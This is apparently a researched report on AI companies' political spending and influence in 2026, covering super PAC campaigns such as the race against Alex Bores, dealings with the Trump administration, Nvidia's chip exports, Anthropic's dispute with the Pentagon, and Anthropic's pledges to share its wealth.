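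### The campaign over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the state's 12th district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the party's primary on June 23 was the decisive contest. By February, Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Sledge (2026) calculated in The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks eventually spent $21.3 million on the race.

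Bores lost even though most of that money supported him. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, while Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million for him, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Public First*. Some counts of the support are higher. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports nearly $19 million from three AI-focused PACs.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan. Leading the Future therefore kept one legislator out of Congress but did not replace him with an opponent of regulation.

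Leading the Future's spending may also have been meant to influence other politicians. Its network spent almost all of its money for attacking candidates on opposing Bores, and all its other spending supported candidates. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that such campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signalled that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input becomes a target, while Public First signalled that such people can count on support. A legislator considering a bill like Bores's has reason to expect heavy spending by opponents and even heavier spending by supporters.

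Arizona Capitol Times reports that Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his safety law. That reason does not involve taxes on AI companies or dividends for citizens. The attack is therefore good evidence of how some AI investors and executives respond to safety rules, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a candidate who wanted to tax them.

Both sides presented the result as a success, or at least as useful. Bores told The Intercept that all the money had made AI a more prominent issue. A week after the primary, Carson said that the project of countering anti-regulatory voices "is winning", Axios reported. That was a generous description, because earlier that month Public First had lost the race that took more than half of its spending. In July Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the group was proud of its record of supporting "a diverse array of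 policymakers and candidates", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### Advertisements that did not mention AI

Koltai's analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat covered more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's money ultimately paid for advertisements with opposite positions on Trump. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while in Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran advertisements with opposite positions on Trump in Texas, where they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

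The New York race was similar. One Jobs and Democracy advertisement said right-wing billionaires wanted to buy the seat and linked them to immigration raids.

Voters' views of AI super PACs may explain the silence. In a survey of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had backed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis. A super PAC that wants tougher AI rules commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But the networks' choice of messages suggests they also expected AI backing to put voters off.

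Leading the Future's advertising on subjects other than AI weakens its claim to be spreading AI's benefits, because a group that expected voters to welcome those benefits would have had good reason to talk about them. The practice is not unusual, however, since political advertisers use whatever persuades people.

### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's two main spending arms made most of their payments through new companies registered in Delaware. Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, according to Bot Mutiny. The payments covered making advertisements, placing them and giving advice.

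Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC on May 5 about two super PACs funded by the AI industry, Think Big and American Mission. At the time, Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending through one company, and American Mission had sent 94.4% through another. Federal law requires a committee to report who really receives its money. According to *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the complaint alleges that the two companies are shells that pass the money on to established consultants and advertising firms, whose names the public never sees. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* adds that both companies were created on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions.

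These are a critic's allegations, and Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The arrangement may hide the suppliers, but not the donors, whose names are in the filings. Campaign Legal Center suggests that some suppliers may not want the public to know that they work for opponents of AI regulation or for both parties at once. That is plausible, because American political consultants usually work for only one party.

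Nobody is likely to settle the question soon. Bot Mutiny reports that by late October the FEC did not have enough members to act on complaints. While the rule can't be enforced, committees have little reason to follow the stricter reading of it.

### The general election

Both networks spent far less after the primaries. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, including about $2.3 million (31%) on competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

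Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The results fit his explanation, but another possible explanation is that a group seeking allies in Congress prefers candidates who are sure to win.

In one large exception, two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost on November 3 to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan reports that Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". About half of the money came from Building the Future, the committee created to help supporters of data centres. It had spent $2.51 million by December 1, all of it on Graham, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

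AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate seats in 2026, according to Tech Influence Watch figures that Stan cites. The South Carolina money alone is about 6% of that total, so the final share for contested general election races was probably somewhat above The Intercept's 5%, but still small.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Democrats did well generally and won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported this and also found that anger about data centres helped to shape key races. Separating the effect of that anger from the national swing would require much closer study than the results alone allow. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according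 to Stan.

#### How to judge a win rate

A super PAC can make its record look better by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. To account for this, White's *Election results* sorts races by how close they looked beforehand. It counts races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" as competitive. In races rated "Likely" or "Solid", it counts money for the favourite as backing a likely winner and money for the other side as backing an underdog. It scores primaries separately, which matters for places like Manhattan, where the November result is a formality but the primary is not.

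Fairshake, the crypto group, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who eventually lost.

White concludes that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Crypto groups account for about $170 million of the total, so the conclusion is mainly about them. For AI groups, the South Carolina race is consistent with this conclusion, but it is only one race.

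White's method measures whether money changed who sits in Congress, but donors may want more than that. A contribution to a safe candidate can still buy gratitude. White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, though lawmakers have less reason to be afraid after November.

### The promised benefits and the national standard

Leading the Future presents itself as a way to bring AI's benefits to the world, and it mainly promotes a single national framework for AI. It has said it supports rules to protect children and improve privacy. But according to Common Dreams, Build American AI has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework, published in March, that would have federal law override state AI laws.

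This fits a loose promise of economic growth, if one accepts that state laws hold growth back, but it does nothing to ensure that growth reaches people who own no shares. The network's choice of candidates doesn't ensure that either. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans and more than a quarter supported Democrats. The two parties in Congress disagree strongly about taxing capital and about the safety net, so a network that cared much about either issue would find it hard to support both parties.

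The same criticism applies to Anthropic, on the other side. In its July statement, the company looked forward to growth "that lets everyone share in the prosperity". But the priorities it listed for Public First Action in February were transparency from AI developers, a strong federal framework, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. These policies may well be worth having, and preventing a disaster benefits everyone, but none of them would pay anyone a share of AI's profits. Anthropic's $40 million, by far its largest known political donation, does not fund that part of its promise.

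Both networks can defend themselves by saying that they want a national standard, which is a legitimate goal. The cost of complying with many different state laws is a real concern, and Congress will eventually have to decide how far federal law should replace them. CNBC (2026) reported that AI companies were positioning themselves to shape the first national legislation, and people with a stake in a law are entitled to argue about it.

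But the two networks mean different things by a national standard. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls Leading the Future's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. That is a little unfair, since a framework could also include federal duties, but the group's nonprofit has been much more specific about overriding state laws than about what would replace them. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it enacts stronger safeguards. Leading the Future could easily answer its critics by publishing the federal duties it would accept in exchange, and then supporting candidates who promise to vote for them.

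## Dealings with the Trump administration

During 2025, AI companies and their executives gave money to Donald Trump's inauguration, to his ballroom and to a political committee that supports him, and the government made several decisions they wanted. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, regained part of its Chinese market. Anthropic refused two of the Pentagon's demands in early 2026 and lost its defence contracts. Outsiders can't tell whether the gifts changed any decision. Hardly any of these dealings were about sharing the gains from AI.

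### Gifts, announcements and decisions in 2025

The table lists the main events in order. The inauguration gifts are in the organising committee's report to the FEC. Most of the other entries come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January | Meta, Google and Nvidia; Sam Altman with his own money | Gave $1 million each to the inauguration |
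| January 21 | OpenAI and Trump | Announced Stargate together, as Trump moved to speed up permits and funding for data centres |
| April | The government | Exempted Apple's products from new tariffs |
| July | The government | Relaxed limits on Nvidia's sales to China |
| August | Apple | Agreed to spend $600 billion on US manufacturing over four years |
| During the year | Greg and Anna Brockman, with their own money | Gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump |
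| During the year | Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft | Pledged money for the White House ballroom |
| December 8 | The government | Allowed Nvidia to sell a more powerful chip to China |
| December 11 | The government | Ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws |

Campaign Legal Center calls the inaugural fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery" and writes that the industry's spending produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. That goes further than the evidence, because bribery requires an agreement to exchange a gift for a decision, and no such agreement is public.

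The Brockmans' gift to the pro-Trump super PAC was separate from the $25 million they gave Leading the Future. It was 25 times what any of the companies in the table gave to the inauguration, but it did not come from OpenAI. In practice, though, the donor and the company are hard to separate. Brockman represented OpenAI when Trump met AI executives in September 2026 to sign a safety agreement, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

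Apple made its promise after receiving a tariff exemption. The exemption also covered other companies' phones and computers, so it was not a private deal, but Apple had more to gain than most because it assembles its products largely in China. Apple may have been repaying the government, trying to avoid the next tariff, or announcing factories it wanted anyway.

A joint announcement also lets a company give a president credit for an investment, and the company loses almost nothing by sharing that credit if it was going to build anyway. At the Stargate launch, Altman told Trump that the project could not have happened without him, but construction at the first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024 under Joe Biden. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) credits Trump with having "driven historic private-sector investment commitments".

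Meta and OpenAI also hired former Trump advisers. Meta appointed one as its president and vice chairman, and OpenAI hired another to lead its global energy policy.

### Nvidia's chip exports to China

For years the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, fearing they would strengthen the Chinese military. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the lost sales at an estimated $50 billion. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times that year.

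The government loosened the limits in two steps. In July it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and in August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. On December 8 he allowed exports of the H200, Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, with a 25% fee, as The Express Tribune's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reported. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* overstates this as lifting the ban, since Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits and only approved customers could buy the H200.

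The rise in lobbying is a sign of how much Nvidia had at stake, but it is poor evidence that the lobbying worked. If Nvidia expected to keep a tenth of the $50 billion as profit, raising the chance of getting permission by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $5 million, more than the whole increase in its lobbying budget. The spending would therefore make sense even if Nvidia expected it to have almost no effect.

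Trump's own explanation for the December decision was that it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to China Daily's *Trump okays export of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations as saying that Trump thought the security risk was lower because Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered everything from no exports to unlimited exports, so the H200 was a middle option.

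Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) connects the decision to Trump's wish for steadier relations with China's president, Xi Jinping. It also reports that the H200 is at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. This is in tension with the argument about Huawei, but both can be true because Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

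*Trump says US will export Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Kapoor, 2025) noted that Huang had been lobbying for permission to export. He may well have been the person who persuaded Trump that a ban would only help Huawei. Persuading a president with an argument is different from buying a decision, but lobbying records don't show which one happened.

#### The government's share

The 25% fee is one of the few arrangements so far that would send an AI company's revenue to the public. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s in a year, the government would collect $2.5 billion, or about $7 per American. That is slightly more than the yearly payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI. However, the government doesn't have to pass the money on to citizens, and the fee is the price of a permit. The fee also gives officials a financial reason to approve exports that they might otherwise block on security grounds.

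Nvidia welcomed the decision to allow sales, but The Express Tribune reported that China's push to avoid American technology made new deals uncertain. State bodies there use more domestic chips, while internet companies still prefer Nvidia's, according to Caixin Global (2025).

### What would show that money changed a decision

Trump campaigned on light regulation of AI before companies gave to his inauguration, so his later support for it is weak evidence that the gifts influenced him. A favourable decision after a gift may mean that the gift worked, or that the company gave to a president who already agreed with it.

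Internal documents would be the most useful evidence of why Trump approved H200 sales to China. He spent weeks discussing the chip with advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Memos from that period, or sworn testimony from officials, could show whether officials recommended the policy on its merits or whether Trump overruled them after a meeting with Huang or a donation.

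Without documents, the next best evidence comes from comparing companies that wanted similar decisions but spent different amounts. The chipmaker AMD raised its lobbying budget in 2025 and Intel cut its own substantially, yet Trump said that the H200 terms would apply to both. This is only weak evidence against the idea that he reserved the favour for companies that paid, because Intel sells few advanced AI chips and had little to gain.

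A record of donors' failed requests would also help, because lists of gifts and favours usually leave them out, which makes giving look more effective than it is. Nvidia, for example, increased its lobbying sevenfold but still could not sell its best chips to China.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's experience is the best available evidence of what can happen when an AI company refuses something the administration wants. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms of use had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*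 (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

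According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. It objected to letting a supplier decide which uses to allow. That is a serious argument, since elected governments, not companies, are supposed to control the military. But if the department has no interest in those two uses, it loses little by ruling them out in a contract.

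On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats contradict each other because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

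In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, but he still refused the department's demands. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with the company and allowed six months for a handover to another provider.

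#### What Anthropic lost

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology. The ban on contractors threatened much more than the $200 million agreement, because many large companies sell to the military. Anthropic, which is suing over the damage, says it lost billions of dollars in business. By late September it was nonetheless preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion.

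#### How rivals responded

Anthropic's competitors took the work, though many of their employees supported Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on the night of the ban. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If those terms are as firm as he described, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was probably as much about Anthropic's public defiance and who had the final say as about the two uses. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

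Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked their company for limits like Anthropic's. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations also filed one, which let tech companies oppose the government's treatment of Anthropic without putting their own names on the brief.

#### The court cases

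Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance". The Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, writing "we are very close here". Lin struck down one of the two designations, Trump's government-wide ban, and the order to contractors. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

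On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

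On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon contracts, but Lin's ruling protects its other business with the government and with defence contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors.

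The refusal cost Anthropic a lot of money, but it was about surveillance and weapons, so it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a loss in order to share wealth. The dispute also gave any company that sells to the government good reason to fear the administration after February 2026. Such a company might donate or offer praise to stay safe rather than to win a favour. The dispute cannot explain the gifts of 2025, which came before it.

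### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei and the leaders of Anthropic's rivals signed the Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) at the White House. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, also signed. The accord followed a series of safety failures at AI companies. The one-page document asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside checks and supervision by an independent part of the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

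Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The Accord refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters it was just "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. By then, each company also "will aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

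These dates make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that all the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never publishes anything.

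One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei over Claude. On September 3 he had written that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Anthropic is therefore agreeing on safety dates with an official who publicly considers it a security threat, so the word "voluntary" slightly overstates how free it is to refuse.

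Companies may also be making concessions that the public cannot see. A June 2 executive order relies on a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced AI systems. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained on September 9 that the administration had not published the framework and that it would give the government priority access under a confidential process.

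The Accord's commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. None concerns sharing economic gains, whether through taxes, wages or public ownership. That scope is reasonable for a safety agreement, but the administration missed a chance to seek such commitments. It had already shown with Nvidia's fee and the government's stake in Intel that it would ask companies for money or shares. In September it dealt with six of the most important AI companies at once, and OpenAI had separately discussed giving the government a stake of up to 5%.

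### Ordinary politics or payment for favours

Much of this conduct is normal for large companies, which meet presidents, lobby for permits and attend announcements whichever party is in power. Google and Microsoft also gave to Biden's inauguration in 2021, though in smaller amounts. An AI company would find it hard to defend refusing to deal with an elected government, and its shareholders could fairly ask why it had left its competitors to influence decisions about exports and electricity.

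The other reading is that companies are paying for favourable treatment, or to avoid harm. The amounts are larger than before, the donors have business before the government, and a federal judge has found that the administration punished a critic. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* warns that business may become harder for companies "that don't pay to play". The appeals court's rejection of the retaliation claim weakens this reading but doesn't rule it out, because the court considered only one designation, not the administration's dealings with companies in general.

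How well each of the two readings fits the evidence varies by case. Nvidia's 25% fee is openly a payment for permission, but Trump announced the rate and the money goes to the government. The ballroom pledges are more troubling because they support a project the president personally wants, and some of the amounts became public only through a leak. The companies could reduce suspicion by publishing the size and date of each gift and the government decisions they were seeking at the time.

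## Anthropic's warnings and its own interests

Anthropic warns that AI may wipe out many office jobs and concentrate wealth to a dangerous degree, and it earns its money by selling that technology to businesses. The company, its founders and its staff have pledged roughly a fifth of its shares to good causes. Those shares are worth a huge sum, but Anthropic still controls the part it pledged, and the founders can legally withdraw their pledges.

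### The forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to make the world much richer and healthier. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that the economy could grow by 10–20% a year, which would double its size every four to seven years. He also thinks rapid medical progress could greatly lengthen human life.

Amodei is much more pessimistic about work. He repeats his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farming, people moved to factories, but he doubts that office workers will have a similar alternative. A graduate who couldn't find work in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI is getting better at all three at once, and it would probably be good at many of the new jobs too.

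Economists often answer that people can specialise in whatever they do *relatively* best, even if machines are better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with a human worker could outweigh what the work is worth. That makes lasting job losses plausible but does little to support the five-year timeline. The timeline depends on how fast businesses adopt AI, and Amodei's estimate of that speed is an informed guess.

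He also worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US economic output, equivalent to $600 billion today, which Elon Musk had already passed by January. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion and personal fortunes in the trillions. He thinks democracy depends partly on the economy needing most people's work, so people who lose their economic value may also lose their political influence.

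### What Anthropic wants governments to do

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, ties its recommendations to the US unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic proposes training grants, wage insurance and incentives for firms to keep their workers. At 10%, it would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance. It proposes basic income and new taxes only for unprecedented levels of unemployment, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* points out.

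This order postpones the measures that would cost Anthropic the most. US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in the 1930s, so it would have to be very high to count as "unprecedented". At 10%, roughly 17 million Americans would be out of work and Anthropic would still not be calling for a new tax. One reason to wait is that a tax designed for mass unemployment could do harm if the unemployment never came. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and workers' share of national income. But Amodei's fear about concentrated wealth doesn't depend on unemployment, because fortunes can grow dangerously large while most people still have jobs.

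One of Anthropic's proposals for 5% unemployment could help the company directly. Some existing investment accounts, meant to give people capital before they need support, can hold only index funds. Anthropic wants more people to qualify for these accounts and wants the accounts to be allowed to hold stakes in AI companies. This would give ordinary people part of the gains, but it would also bring AI companies new buyers for their shares. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026).

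Amodei personally goes further on tax. In the January essay he calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, though he objects to "poorly designed wealth taxes". He tells billionaires to support a good version, because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Fortune (2026) reported that in June he suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

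An earlier Anthropic policy paper discussed taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and customers pay for. Anthropic did not endorse any of these taxes, according to a summary by the technology firm Eastgate Software. Anthropic did acknowledge that the taxes could reduce AI developers' revenue and profits, according to a summary by AllMind. A 3% tax on revenue, for example, would have cost Anthropic about $500 million in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei deserves some credit for discussing taxes that his own company would pay, but neither he nor Anthropic has yet settled on a rate for them.

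### What Anthropic and its people have promised to pay

Anthropic writes that it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, including some that private firms don't normally pay for. The table lists the main sums. Most come from *'Voluntary, revocable'*, a Fortune article on the fine print (Canelakes, 2026). The fund and the founders' pledge are valued at $83 a share, Anthropic's listing price in November 2026. The staff figures are TechCrunch estimates at $95 a share.

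| Promise | Amount | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Program (2025) | $10 million | Public statement |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Public statement |
| Claude Corps, a fellowship placing early-career workers at nonprofits | $150 million | Public statement |
| Grants to San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million through 2027 | Pledge to a local foundation, with the first $500,000 paid |
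| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Shares already set aside, in a company Anthropic owns |
| Staff donations | About $23 billion | Staff pledges |
| Anthropic's matching of staff donations | About $53 billion | Terms in plan documents filed with US regulators |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | About $112 billion | Nothing legally binding |

The research money is large by the standards of the field. Anthropic's *Economic Research* says most projects will receive $5–30 million, so the $200 million could pay for about seven to 40 of them. OpenAI's grants for work on its own proposals averaged about $71,000 in cash. Anthropic especially wants pilots that others could greatly expand. This is sensible because even $200 million would not go far as direct support for people who lose their jobs.

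The research fund and the fellowship are still a small sacrifice for Anthropic, together costing about two days of its third-quarter revenue. Only the promises made in shares could redistribute much wealth.

#### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18. The company says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay "specific populations", such as workers hurt by AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund would bring the total promised for public benefit, including the earlier pledges by founders and staff, to roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

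Anthropic reportedly took no part in the talks about a public wealth fund that OpenAI held with the White House. This is weak evidence that it was unwilling to join, since it was suing the administration over the Pentagon dispute for much of that time. Anthropic's own fund starts with the same percentage that OpenAI discussed giving the government, but Anthropic keeps the shares. This avoids making the government a part-owner of a company it regulates, but it also leaves citizens with no claim on the money and no vote on how to spend it.

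The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving. That is an advantage if the aim is to pay displaced workers, but the rules that keep a charity's assets for public purposes don't automatically apply to a limited liability company. OpenAI's foundation shares directors with OpenAI's business, but it is a separate nonprofit that two state attorneys general supervise. Anthropic has promised more detail on governance in the coming months and has not said when payments will begin.

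Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. That baseline is the $83 listing price, according to a TechCrunch report that Canelakes cites, so the first increase could come at about $124.50. Anthropic hasn't yet published the later milestones. If the company's value rose tenfold, the fund could own about 41% of it if every step is measured from the original baseline, but only 15% if each is measured from the one before. OpenAI's old profit cap worked on a similar principle and was far more generous at the top, but it was part of a contract, while Anthropic's increases are at the board's discretion.

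If the fund paid out 4% of its $70 billion each year, it would distribute $2.8 billion a year. That is about $8 for each American, or $2,800 for each of a million people who had lost their jobs, which would help but not replace a salary.

#### The founders' wealth and votes

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At $83 a share, the remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion per founder on average. The company's registration document calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could legally give nothing.

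In his January essay, Amodei argued that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic's founders have not arranged to give up much power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and is held by a company the founders own. Sataua reported that a founder can give away 98% of their stake and still have a say in how that share's votes are cast.

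A Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' control. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. But the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a blogger who follows AI safety (Mowshowitz, 2026). Founder control could protect Anthropic's mission from shareholders who only want higher profits. It also leaves great power with very few people, and in February 2026 Amodei admitted to being "somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies had gained (Fortune, 2026).

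### Selling the technology

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It brought in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Much of this revenue comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do other office work. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, partly because they expect Claude to take over much more of that work.

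Anthropic writes that it is "not seeking job displacement" and wants to prevent or minimise it. Amodei says customers can use AI either to do the same work with fewer people or to do more with the people they have, and that AI companies can steer them towards the second. He concedes that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who mainly want to cut costs.

That concession is honest, and it shows how little Anthropic can do alone. If it refused to sell to a company planning layoffs, the company could buy from OpenAI or Google. That is a good reason to want rules for the whole industry, and Anthropic itself says that voluntary action is no substitute for government action. It is a weaker excuse for not acting where Anthropic has a choice, such as whether to publish how often its largest customers cut staff after adopting Claude. Its Economic Index already reports how people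 use its models, by industry and task, but usage data alone doesn't show who lost a job.

### The Gulf memo

In 2025 Amodei told staff in a leaked message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder recalled that he had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic had once refused Saudi money on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

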